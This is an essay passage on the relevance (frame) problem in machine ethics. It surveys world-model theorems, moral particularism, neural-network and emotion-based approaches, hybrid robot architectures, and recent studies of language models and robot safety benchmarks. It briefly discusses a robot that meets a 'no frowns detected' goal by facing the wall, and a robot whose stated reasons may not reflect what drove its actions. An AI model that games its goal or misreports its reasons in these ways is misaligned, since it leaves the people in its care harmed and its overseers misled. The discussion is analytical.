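Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions behind the many-goals theorem. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses by the current state and goal alone will exceed any given failure rate below 100 percent on some deep enough goal. Real agents have accurate models only of the parts of the world their successes depend on, and an agent may do well with a completely wrong model of the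 rest. Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. But their basic procedure needs the transition's true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to check the agent's model of a danger that has already been measured, but not to find an unknown one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem, with somewhat larger errors, to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the whole state of the world. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the actual state of the world, and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all.

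This matters for how a designer states a moral goal. If the robot's goal is for Edith to be comfortable, it needs some information about what makes her comfortable. It doesn't need that information if the goal is for its camera to detect no frowns, because it can meet that goal by facing the wall, even when Edith is uncomfortable.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that agents need memory as well as predictions, even if they only have to do well on average. Suppose that two histories end in the same observation, but an event is 90 percent likely after one and 10 percent likely after the other. An agent that must bet on the event and can't tell the histories apart wins half the time on average, whether it always bets the same way or bets at random. An agent that can tell them apart wins 90 percent of the time, so the first agent's success rate is about 44 percent lower.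 The result generalizes the earlier calculation about filming Edith, in which one stored bit made the difference.

Nayebi also shows that transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose Edith falls on half of all nights, whether or not she takes her tablet. The tablet may make no difference on any night, or it may cause a fall on half the nights and prevent one on the other half. The probabilities are identical in both cases, so a robot that knew only these could not tell, after a fall, whether the tablet caused it. A robot that has to explain or apologize for what it did would need more than the model these theorems guarantee.

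### Does the agent consult its model?

An observer might recover a model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent never consults one. Richens and colleagues accept this. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous book, for example, could list the right first move for every goal and every situation. An observer could use it to work out how often the door sticks, but nothing in the book makes predictions. Müller's Weather Rock likewise carries information about the rain without using it.

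The objection is correct, but a book of stored answers is not a practical way to build a general agent. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no machine could store an answer for each. A real agent has to compute its answers from something far more compact. This plausibly works rather like a model, but showing that it does requires intervening inside the agent, as Bush and colleagues did.

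For the designer of a moral machine, the objection also matters less than it might seem, because either a person must write the information in or a training process must extract it from experience, whether or not the robot consults a model. The results therefore give reason to doubt that a robot could be good at many long tasks without ever acquiring such information. They do not weaken Brooks's objection to a central description written by engineers, since a trained network need not contain one.

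### What long-range and varied duties require

Edith's robot has to wake her at three, keep the floor dry where she will walk, and decide when a tablet is safe. It must also take on new duties from her or her brother. A robot that does this reliably is close to the kind of agent the theorems describe, so it will need predictive information about the household, at least implicitly.

The theorems' guarantees are weakest where the moral stakes may be highest, such as when a harm is rare. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that pushing a door open will knock over someone behind it. For the agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error in this probability can be as large as 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The robot could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating the accident as impossible. It would have to handle goals of depth 22,000 to bring the guaranteed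 error down to 0.001.

Irreversible harm is another problem, because the proof assumes that the agent can always return to where it was and try again. A robot that has disclosed Edith's diagnosis can't do that. If an outcome can happen only once, the observer can offer the robot a choice about only a single attempt. That choice reveals at most whether the robot treats the outcome as more likely than not, which is far too crude for deciding about an overdose.

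The model also covers only what the agent's goals depend on. Nayebi calls the necessity of a world model "task-relative", meaning that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals don't depend on. Suppose a company trains a household robot on thousands of errands and scores it by whether the right object arrives on time. The robot may learn to predict which doors stick, when the hallway is busy and where Edith will be standing. But if its scores never depended on whether she had agreed to let it into her room, it could become excellent at every errand without learning to tell whether she had.

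## Can trained sensitivity or emotion pick out what matters?

Most people would notice at once that Edith hadn't agreed to let them into her room, without going through a list of moral rules. A designer might therefore try to give the robot whatever lets people do this. Some philosophers think it is a trained sensitivity to moral situations that no set of rules fully captures, and others think it is largely emotion.

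### From relevance to moral principles

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that the relevance problem tells us something about morality itself. In outline, the argument has six steps:

1. Cognitive scientists often describe thinking as computation over representations, in which the mind manipulates stored descriptions by rules that a programmer could write down.
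2. A system that works this way gets into difficulty when almost anything it knows might be relevant, as Dennett's robots did.
3. People usually cope with such situations, so they probably don't rely on this kind of computation alone.
4. Moral judgement is open-ended in the same way, because almost any fact can turn out to bear on what someone ought to do.
5. People's moral competence is therefore probably not a matter of applying exceptionless rules to stored descriptions.
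6. If people can master morality without such rules, there is less reason to think that morality must consist of them.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose Edith's brother asks the robot how she slept. Whether it should tell him may depend on whether she minds his knowing, whether he is about to drive her to hospital, or whether he is looking for an excuse to move her into a care home. A designer could list all of these, but it would be easy to think of more.

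If people don't consult rules, something else must guide them. Horgan and Timmons suggest that moral knowledge is built into the lasting structure of a person's mind and shapes judgements without the person having to recall it. They call this knowledge morphological. The connection strengths in a trained neural network are roughly similar, because they affect every output but the network never retrieves them as statements.

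This idea still allows for principles of a kind. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people mostly judge by gut feeling and make up their reasons afterwards. In *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, Horgan and Timmons reply that a principle can guide a judgement without anyone consulting it, so the reason someone gives afterwards may still be the real one.

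### Principles with exceptions

Moral particularism is the view that whether an action is right depends on how its morally relevant features combine in its particular context, not on principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motivation for the view is that principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too. For example, a care robot should not read Edith's letters unless she asks it to, and even then it should not if her brother has bullied her into asking. Moral generalists hold that morality rests on principles, though they disagree about what kind.

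Particularists usually claim that no finite list of exceptionless principles covers morality. Many also claim that the same feature can count in favour of one action and against another. Edith's enjoyment is normally a reason for the robot to do something, but if she would enjoy frightening the child next door, her enjoyment arguably makes the act worse. The two claims are independent, because someone could accept the example and still think a complete principle states when enjoyment counts against an action.

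Generalists can reply that exceptions don't show that there are no principles, because a principle does not have to settle every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes the position of W. D. Ross, who listed "prima facie duties" such as gratitude. On his view, an act of gratitude is always in some sense obligatory, but a more important duty can outweigh it. Other generalists add a hedge, as in "lying is wrong, other things being equal", or treat principles as defaults that hold unless something defeats them. "Lying is wrong" may be true in much the way that "dogs have four legs" is true even though some dogs have three.

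For a robot's designer, though, the hedge brings back the relevance problem. Reiter's default logic already handles hedged rules, but it checks only for defeaters that follow from the robot's description of the world. If a doctor has just given Edith a sedative, the promise to wake her at three may no longer be a good reason to do so. The robot will draw this conclusion only if it knows about the sedative and can connect it to the promise.

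### Does psychology settle what morality is like?

The weakest part of Horgan and Timmons's argument is the step from how people make moral judgements to what morality is like. A cricketer can catch a ball without solving the equations that describe its path. Similarly, morality could have exceptionless principles that nobody uses when making moral judgements. Horgan and Timmons say only that the frame problem "bodes well" for the view that morality has no such principles, but even that overstates the support it gives. The argument does undermine one reason for believing in such principles, which is that nobody could learn right from wrong without them.

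They might answer that moral truth, unlike the path of a ball, depends partly on what competent judges would say. Psychology would then bear on morality more directly. But a process that consults no rule can still produce judgements that some rule describes, though that rule may be enormously long. In a 2013 article in *Topoi*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini calls a moral standard surveyable if it is short enough to serve as a premise in practical reasoning. A designer gains little from a principle that is true but unsurveyable, because nobody could write it down or check that a robot was following it.

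The argument also does not rule out all machines, because it concerns only programs that apply rules to sentence-like descriptions, and a computer can run other kinds of program. If training can give a person moral sensitivity, it might do the same for a neural network.

### A network trained on moral cases

After critics asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini applied the idea by building a small network, the Moral Case Classifier.

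The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. Guarini feeds it a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self-defence". After each phrase, the network copies the values of its hidden units to the context units, which serve as working memory while it processes the next phrase. Its vocabulary covers two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

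Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The network learned much faster when it had to classify the case after each part instead of only at the end, and some versions could learn only this way.

Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys. In the training data, Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape one as impermissible. The network was trained on four examples of each and then gave the corresponding verdict on all 33 test cases of each kind.

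Guarini also examined how the network, which was trained without information about which cases were alike, represented the cases internally. Each case produces 24 numbers in the hidden units, so it corresponds to a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini measured the distance from a point to a group of cases, adjusting for how the group is spread out. A case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible.

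Guarini's explanation is that killing always pushes a case towards "impermissible" and escaping a burden always pushes it towards "permissible", but the strengths of these pushes differ between the network's two stages of processing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing counts for −5 in the hidden units and escaping a burden for +6, so the total of +1 puts the case on the permissible side. If the connections to the output change the strengths to −6 and +5, the total becomes −1 and the verdict is "impermissible". Two further tests fit this account. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless blank and added that someone escaped a burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

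On this reading, the network behaves more as Ross would expect than as a strict particularist would. Guarini argues that it could hardly do otherwise, because if killing did not usually count against an action, the network could not use what it learned from one case to judge the next and would have to store every verdict separately. This is a strong objection to extreme particularism, but Dancy's version allows a feature to count for or against an action by default, and lets context reverse that default.

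Guarini also gives an example without a computer, in which a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave and the people behind him will die unless he moves. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another by wounding him badly, and in a third by asking him to try a little harder. Even someone who thinks all three are permissible will find the killing more like the wounding than like the request. The natural explanation is that killing still counts against the act even when saving lives outweighs it. A robot that treated an outweighed harm as no harm would have no reason to look for a less harmful way to save the others.

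The experiment shows that a network can learn to weigh moral features without anyone writing down their weights, but not that it can find the features. Guarini had chosen the phrases, and a phrase such as "freedom from an imposed burden" already contains much moral interpretation. If Jack had begged Jill to let him die, the network would have had no input for it. Guarini (2013) adds in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that such a network cannot represent its reasons or offer them to anyone, so some other process would have to extract them.

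### Emotion as a filter

Emotions might help pick out the relevant features. In 1987 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed that emotions spare people the paralysis of Dennett's robots. An emotion makes some features of a situation stand out and, while it lasts, keeps much of what the person knows from affecting their thinking. In this respect, fear resembles the blink in Fodor's example. De Sousa thought that people learn what to feel from "paradigm scenarios", which pair a type of situation with a normal response to it. Children first meet these scenarios in daily life, and stories and art later refine them.

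In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, William Seager suggests that we experience things as dangerous, attractive or unfair in much the way that we experience them as coloured. Such responses can be learned. Nobody is born afraid of red lights, but a warning light on the instrument panel can instantly terrify a pilot. Physics may contain no such properties as danger or unfairness, but experiencing the world as if it did lets us respond quickly to opportunities and threats. Evolution keeps these responses roughly accurate, because creatures that consistently feel the wrong things tend not to survive.

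Seager thinks this also explains some spectacular lapses. In one of his examples, a worker was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour. It was too dark to see how high the water had risen, so he lit a cigarette lighter, missing the very simple inference that the flame could ignite the vapour. In Seager's view, people make such mistakes when their emotions fail to bring the crucial fact to their attention.

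Seager admits that it is a big assumption that the brain directs emotions to what is really relevant, and that nobody can yet say how it does so. Without such an account, the theory can explain both noticing the danger and missing it, but can't be used to predict which will happen. The appeal to evolution is also less reassuring in ethics than in matters of survival, because a person who feels nothing on seeing a stranger's private letter can still live a long life, whereas a person with no fear of heights may fall.

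In *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, the philosopher Madeleine Ransom gives a more specific objection, using Wheeler's distinction between finding what is relevant within a context and working out which context one is in. She accepts that emotions help with the first task. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that past experience attaches good or bad feelings to options and outcomes, and that these feelings help people discard bad options quickly. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, each with ten possible consequences, each of which has ten more. A full search would examine 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 items. If bad feelings eliminated seven of every ten items as soon as the robot examined them, it would examine only 10 + 30 + 90 = 130.

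But Ransom argues that emotions can't identify the context, because what we feel about something usually already depends on the context. A knife seems useful when we are making supper but frightening when someone threatens us with it. She also borrows Darwin's example of soup in a man's beard, which is disgusting although neither soup nor beards usually are. A person must already have recognized the situation to attach the right feeling to the knife, and recognizing the situation is the hard part.

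Ransom gives two replies to the objection that some feelings need no context, as when a rabbit runs from a diving hawk whatever it was doing before. The first is that few things are as consistently bad for people as a hawk is for a rabbit. The second is that a reflex like the rabbit's is not the flexible intelligence that a solution to the frame problem has to explain.

Ransom may be too quick to assume that recognition has to come before emotion. A dark street, a stranger and a knife could trigger fear before the person has formed any view about what is happening, and the fear could then direct attention to the exits. But this works only if the person's brain has learned to respond to that combination and not to the same knife in a kitchen. Learning therefore has to explain why fear arises in the right situations, which is Ransom's main point. An engineer who adds a "fear" variable to a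 robot still has to make the right situations raise it.

Damasio's patients, who have damage to a region at the front of the brain, often make disastrous decisions in their own lives, apparently because they can't use such feelings to guide them. Yet in the laboratory they give sensible answers to moral and social problems, which Ransom takes as evidence that emotions are not needed for every kind of practical reasoning. But an experimenter who describes a moral problem has already picked out most of what matters, so the patients' answers are better evidence about reasoning from a description than about noticing what belongs in one.

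### A robot that learns from other people's distress

Arkin's guilt variable made a robot more cautious after a harm its designers had listed. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, want a robot to find out for itself what is harmful. In their central example, it watches one person hit another, and the victim cries out. The robot should recognize that this was bad, work out who was responsible, and perhaps intervene.

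They think this takes seven competences. The robot needs values rooted in its own body, such as keeping its battery charged, and a period of development among people. It needs social emotions and the ability to learn by watching others. It also has to perceive causes, learn the consequences of actions and understand what other agents are trying to do.

Their model of emotion has four basic quantities. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad, frustration follows when the good thing fails to happen, and relief follows when the bad thing does. The overall value of an emotional state is

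V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

Social emotions follow the same pattern. Shame is the expectation of blame, and pride is the expectation of praise. After an event, the value of the robot's new state is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If the robot expects Edith's thanks, valued at 0.8, and gets a reaction valued at only 0.2, its new state has a value of −0.6. The robot can use values like these to choose between actions. When it sees someone hit a person who then cries out, it lowers the value of hitting, as it would if it had hit the person itself.

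Such a robot could still learn only that hitting is bad, without storing what hitting leads to. With the sixth competence, the robot stores pairs of actions and outcomes, from its own experience or from watching others, and can search them in either direction. If it wants Edith to be comfortable, it can look for an action that has made her comfortable before. In more elaborate versions, the prediction also depends on the state of the robot and its surroundings. Balkenius and colleagues start from bodies and feelings instead of logic, but still conclude that a moral robot must be able to predict what its actions will do.

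The proposal has some experimental support, mostly from research on people. In one experiment, participants watched animations in which an object exposed another object to a dangerous fireball, and judged which of two such acts was worse. A model that used only physical factors, such as force, distance and contact, predicted 80 percent of their choices. Programs that detect emotion in faces and voices also existed when Balkenius and colleagues wrote. But their paper only outlines a robot, and they report no trials of a machine with all seven competences.

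The robot proposed by Balkenius and colleagues would depend heavily on visible reactions. If Edith's brother reads her diary while she is out, nobody cries out, so the robot has nothing to learn from. It might also misjudge someone with Parkinson's disease, whose face may show little of what they feel. The researchers give the example of a community in which raising a flag upside down is a terrible thing to do. Their robot would struggle to learn this because the offence lies in what the flag stands for. They hope language would help.

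Another difficulty is that the robot would learn from whoever was around. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment in which young children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. They accept that a robot might likewise learn what the people around it treat as right, even though those people may be wrong. If Edith's family had always ignored her wishes and she had stopped protesting, the robot might learn that her wishes don't matter.

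### Fast reactions and slower reflection

In *Between Rules and Reasoning*, Tennant (2026) calls the tension between learning from data and imposing formal constraints the central challenge of machine ethics. Designers can try to get the benefits of both with a hybrid architecture, which joins fast reactive behaviours to a slower part that reasons or plans. Such designs are common in robotics. In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) proposes a moral version based on Haidt's account of human judgement.

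The fast part consists of rules that fire when a pattern matches the current situation. Kuipers takes the patterns from six pairs that Haidt identified: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and liberty and oppression. For instance, a harm occurs when one agent causes another to go from happy or satisfied to sad or needy. A match produces an immediate positive or negative evaluation, which can also serve as a reward while the robot learns how to respond.

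A slower process then explains and justifies the reaction, and can look for a better way to describe a difficult case. Other people's examples and arguments change the robot's reactions more slowly still. Conclusions from these slower processes become new fast rules. Suppose the robot mentions Edith's diagnosis to a visitor and she objects. After working out what went wrong, it could acquire a rule that stops it next time without deliberation. This would ease Kasenberg's problem of the robot that thinks too long, at least in familiar situations.

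Reflection can also bring in facts that a quick judgement leaves out. Kuipers discusses a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a man sedated for a routine colonoscopy and giving them his organs. A simple count of lives favours the killing, but if people learned that surgeons did this, many would avoid colonoscopies and some would die of undetected cancer. Kuipers thinks the usual way of posing the problem wrongly excludes such effects.

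The robot would need some way to think of future patients. Kuipers suggests adapting methods from programs that reason about physical systems. These programs build a model from pieces that seem relevant and assume that nothing else matters. The robot needs that assumption to finish reasoning, but the assumption is safe only if the robot has chosen the right pieces. Kuipers lists this as an open question, so the slow part of the design does not yet solve the relevance problem.

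A hybrid robot must also decide when to stop and think. Suppose its fast part checks the situation once a second for 12 hours a day, and 1 percent of those 43,200 checks wrongly trigger reflection. At 30 seconds each, the 432 false alarms would take up more than three and a half hours a day. A designer could make the alarm less sensitive, but the robot would then miss more of the cases that only look ordinary, such as a cheerful request from Edith that her brother has pressed her to make.

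If Haidt is right that reflection mainly justifies what the fast part has already done, the robot may give Edith a plausible reason that had no influence on its behaviour. Horgan and Timmons's reply to Haidt allows that the stated reason may be the real one, but an engineer should test this. If the robot says it stayed out of the bedroom because Edith was asleep, the engineer can repeat the scene with Edith awake and see whether it goes in.

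Engineers have built many robots that combine reactive control with planning, but Kuipers's moral architecture is a proposal. Kuipers wrote in 2016 that recognizing the moral content of images was beyond the computer vision of the time. In one of his example pictures, an older boy seems to be taking a younger boy's lunch money, but even a human viewer can't be completely certain that it shows bullying.

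### Specialists that compete for attention

Some part of Kuipers's robot has to decide which facts belong in the model. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars argued in 2005 that no single part has to make this decision. They drew on Baars's global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialist processes working in parallel. These processes compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's message to all the others. Any that can contribute then compete in turn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the proposal, the specialist processes share the job of determining relevance, and the workspace combines their contributions from different domains, one state after another.

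Using parallel specialists answers part of Fodor's worry that anything could be relevant to anything. A central reasoner that took a tenth of a second to check each of a thousand areas of knowledge would need 100 seconds. A thousand specialists working at once could do it in a tenth of a second, and each would only have to determine whether the current message bears on its own area.

The design could help with the curtains in Edith's bedroom, a case that the separate modules of Dennis and Fisher's ethical arbiter had difficulty handling. The robot's plan to open them enters the workspace. A specialist that tracks what Edith is doing then adds that she is getting dressed. Another specialist, which monitors the street, had not responded to the plan alone, but the combination of open curtains and a person undressed makes its information about the roofer opposite relevant. The robot leaves the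 curtains closed. No single specialist has to represent the whole situation, and the robot does not have to search everything it knows.

However, the competition between specialists needs a measure of importance. A specialist that detects a boiling kettle may have a stronger signal than one that detects a possible breach of privacy, and if signal strength decides, the privacy warning may never reach the other specialists. A designer could give moral warnings priority, but then an oversensitive privacy specialist might keep the robot from attending to the kettle. Training might set the balance if it included enough situations in which privacy mattered but another specialist had a stronger signal.

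Shanahan and Baars proposed an account of how the brain picks out what is relevant, not a tested design for a moral robot. Their account also assumes that suitable specialists exist. If no specialist in Edith's robot responds to the sight of a person on the roof opposite, information about the roofer never enters the competition, and the robot opens the curtains.

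## Do today's learned systems notice what is morally relevant?

The developers of today's AI systems train one large neural network on an enormous amount of text, and often on images and video. They don't write a specialist for people on roofs, a list of morally relevant features or any frame axioms. The network still responds to roofers, curtains and much else that nobody listed, and researchers have begun to measure whether it responds to these things when they matter morally.

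### How a trained network weights its inputs

A language model predicts what follows a stretch of text. In training, an algorithm adjusts billions of connection strengths to make the words that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers.

Most language models rely on a mechanism called attention. As the network processes each word, it scores the earlier words for how much each should influence the result. It then converts the scores s into shares that add up to 1:

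share of word i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose the text is "Edith has refused filming. It is Tuesday. The kettle is on. Should the robot film her exercises?" and, for simplicity, each of the first three sentences counts as one word. If their scores are 4, 1 and 1 (invented numbers), the refusal gets 91 percent of the influence and the other two about 4.5 percent each. If the question were about tea, the kettle might get the largest share. A real network does this with many sets of scores in each of dozens of layers, and it learned in training how to calculate them.

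This is not classical reasoning, because the network has no axioms and doesn't deduce its answer from written rules. It compares each word with all the earlier ones, but Dennett's third robot had a harder job, since it had to derive every implication before labelling it irrelevant. For a text of 1,000 words, one set of scores takes about 500,000 comparisons, which a modern chip can do in a tiny fraction of a second. The network's general knowledge, such as the fact that a video can embarrass someone, is built into its connection strengths, and the network uses it without searching through it. That makes the knowledge morphological in Horgan and Timmons's sense.

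The network also differs from the reflexes in Brooks's robots, where a fixed signal triggers a fixed response. The effect of "the kettle is on" depends on the rest of the text, including anything said hours earlier that is still in it. Some trained networks also plan internally, as the Sokoban player did, and many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

Robots increasingly use a related kind of network, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Like the household robot scored only on its errands, such a model may never learn that consent matters, because it learns largely from recordings of robots doing tasks.

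### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with people. Six language models and members of the public read short moral stories, then listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, said why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information worth having. Other people then chose the better of two answers on each of these five tasks.

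The first experiment used 12 stories from published research and 590 judges. The second used 12 new stories and 586 judges. For the new stories, the researchers removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

Kilov and colleagues report each model's performance as a coefficient β relative to the human answers. A coefficient of β corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−β)) that a judge prefers the model's answer. GPT-4o's coefficient of 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the published stories therefore means that it would win about 58 percent of the time. The table converts the other statistically significant results in the same way:

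| Model | Preferred to the human answer, published stories | Preferred to the human answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four of the six models did better than people on the published stories. On the new stories, none did better and three did worse. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models seem to have trouble noticing what matters rather than reasoning about it. The philosophers did no better than the public.

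In each experiment, 22 people answered three stories each. The researchers kept the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer. This makes the models look worse than they would against an average person, but it can't easily explain the reversal, because the researchers did the same in both experiments. But the new stories differed from the old ones in several ways at once, and the models may have seen the published stories in training, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from irrelevant detail and how much from unfamiliarity.

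### Has the gap closed?

Later studies have tested whether irrelevant material still misleads models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional passage, such as a description of a foul smell, before an unrelated moral choice. In one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant passages lowered the average probability of the clearly right action by more than 30 percentage points. But pleasant and neutral passages also lowered that probability, so much of the drop may have come from the extra text rather than its mood. The larger GPT-4.1 was often little affected. Shaw and colleagues note that irrelevant details influence people too, citing experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful.

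Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic conclusion than the 2025 study. They had eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories with and without added noise, such as an emotional passage, irrelevant detail or an unrelated chat history. A separate program converted each list into numbers and measured how similar in meaning the two lists for each story were. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed but seems to have changed their overall content much less.

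An average like this can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists five features for the clean story but misses one in the noisy version, perhaps that Edith had said no. If the other four have matches that score 0.9 and the missing one's best match scores only 0.6, the average is 0.84, which is within the range of the good results. The researchers point out that a model could also get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time. GPT-5.4 wrote the stories, so they may also contain the kinds of features that language models easily pick out.

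A morally sensitive model should also change its answer when a relevant fact changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models by varying the consequences of an action, the emotional content of the story and how closely the people in it were related. Nearly all the models shifted their choices, but a model that agreed with people about the original story did not necessarily shift as they did. For example, a model might agree with most people that a robot may tell a visitor about Edith's illness if she has allowed it, but respond differently from them when told that the visitor is her estranged son.

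The newer models are probably better than those of 2025 at ignoring distractions. But none of these three studies repeats the comparison with people on stories full of irrelevant detail, so they don't show that the gap has closed.

### A reasoning model above a fast policy

Many current robots have a hybrid architecture in which both parts are trained networks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 monitors the room, talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress. It passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which moves the robot's body. The reasoning model can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

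Speed is one reason for the division. The chipmaker Nvidia found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, succeeded at far more simulated tasks than a specialized action model, but took about 285 times as long per call. If the action model took a tenth of a second, the general one would take nearly half a minute. Some researchers still let a general model control a robot arm directly. This is harder with more complicated bodies. Anthropic found that the general models it tested could not control humanoid robots without a separately trained policy.

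Google DeepMind tests such systems for semantic safety, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes as respecting the countless common-sense constraints of working around people. A robot that never collides with anything could still hand a hot coffee to a toddler. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the company's first benchmark for this, ASIMOV, with about 500,000 situations based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. It also describes how to generate a "constitution", a set of written rules for a robot, from such data. The highest alignment rate was 84.3 percent.

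Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. In one of its scenarios, a three-year-old has one of their grandmother's pills in their mouth, and the model has to choose the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 percent on questions like this. Models did worse when the test came closer to what a robot has to do:

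- The best score for judging how a proposed action would affect the risk was 74 percent, and the best score for judging how severe an injury would be after the action was 66 percent.
- When the danger appeared in a short video instead of a written description, Claude's accuracy was 27 percent lower and GPT-5's was 40 percent lower.
- In another test, a model received a photograph and a limit on the robot's abilities, such as a maximum weight, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Models broke the limit in between 38.6 and 75 percent of cases.

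Training can reduce such errors. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 more examples of the photograph test, and the model then broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a reasoning model while it directs an action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a catalogue of the company's benchmarks, the reasoning model has to refuse tasks that break its operating rules, stop the robot in an emergency, withhold tasks the action model can't do, and ask for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 improved significantly on its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu 2026) describes ER 2 stopping a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarting it once the area is clear.

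These advances help systems notice physical danger, but do little to help them notice matters of privacy, promises or consent. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, which would probably rule out giving Edith her medicine.

### Solved, dissolved or hidden?

Before most of these systems existed, the philosopher Lisa Miracchi argued in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (2020) that computation alone would not solve the frame problem. She starts from the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you don't arrive empty-handed. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in any number of phrasings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words might instead be a request for advice on how to invite someone else, and a guest carrying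 a bottle of wine may intend to keep it. So no fixed set of sights and sounds corresponds to an invitation, and no fixed set of movements corresponds to bringing a gift.

In Miracchi's view, an intelligent agent responds to what things mean, whereas a program responds only to the form of its inputs. Meaning depends on how the agent relates to the world around it, so a program can imitate an intelligent agent only when the body and surroundings are tightly controlled. Miracchi thought this explained why deep neural networks did not transfer well to new problems.

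Miracchi was nevertheless optimistic about building intelligent machines. An animal keeps its temperature steady through several mechanisms, and if one fails, others usually compensate. By analogy, she saw the updated frame problem as how to organize computation, a body and an environment so that the whole system uses what is relevant. She recommended starting with simple robots and gradually making their abilities more complex.

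Her prediction about tightly controlled conditions has not held up well for text. Current language models can recognize a dinner invitation in almost any wording, though nobody wrote a rule for each one. The best models have largely solved the relevance problem, if solving it means usually finding what matters in a written description without freezing.

A follower of Dreyfus might say that the problem no longer arises, because a trained network doesn't add relevance in a separate step and so Dreyfus's regress of rules never starts. This explains why the network can produce an answer, but it gives no reason to expect a good one.

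Others think the problem remains in a new form, which *Machines of Meaning* (2024) calls the "prediction frame problem". On this view, language models work only in well-defined, static environments, because they are limited to their original training data and can't take in new symbols as people start to use them. This is too strong. If someone tells a current model that a red cushion on Edith's chair means she wants no visitors, it can apply the convention at once. But it won't apply it next week unless something stores the instruction and puts it back into the model's input.

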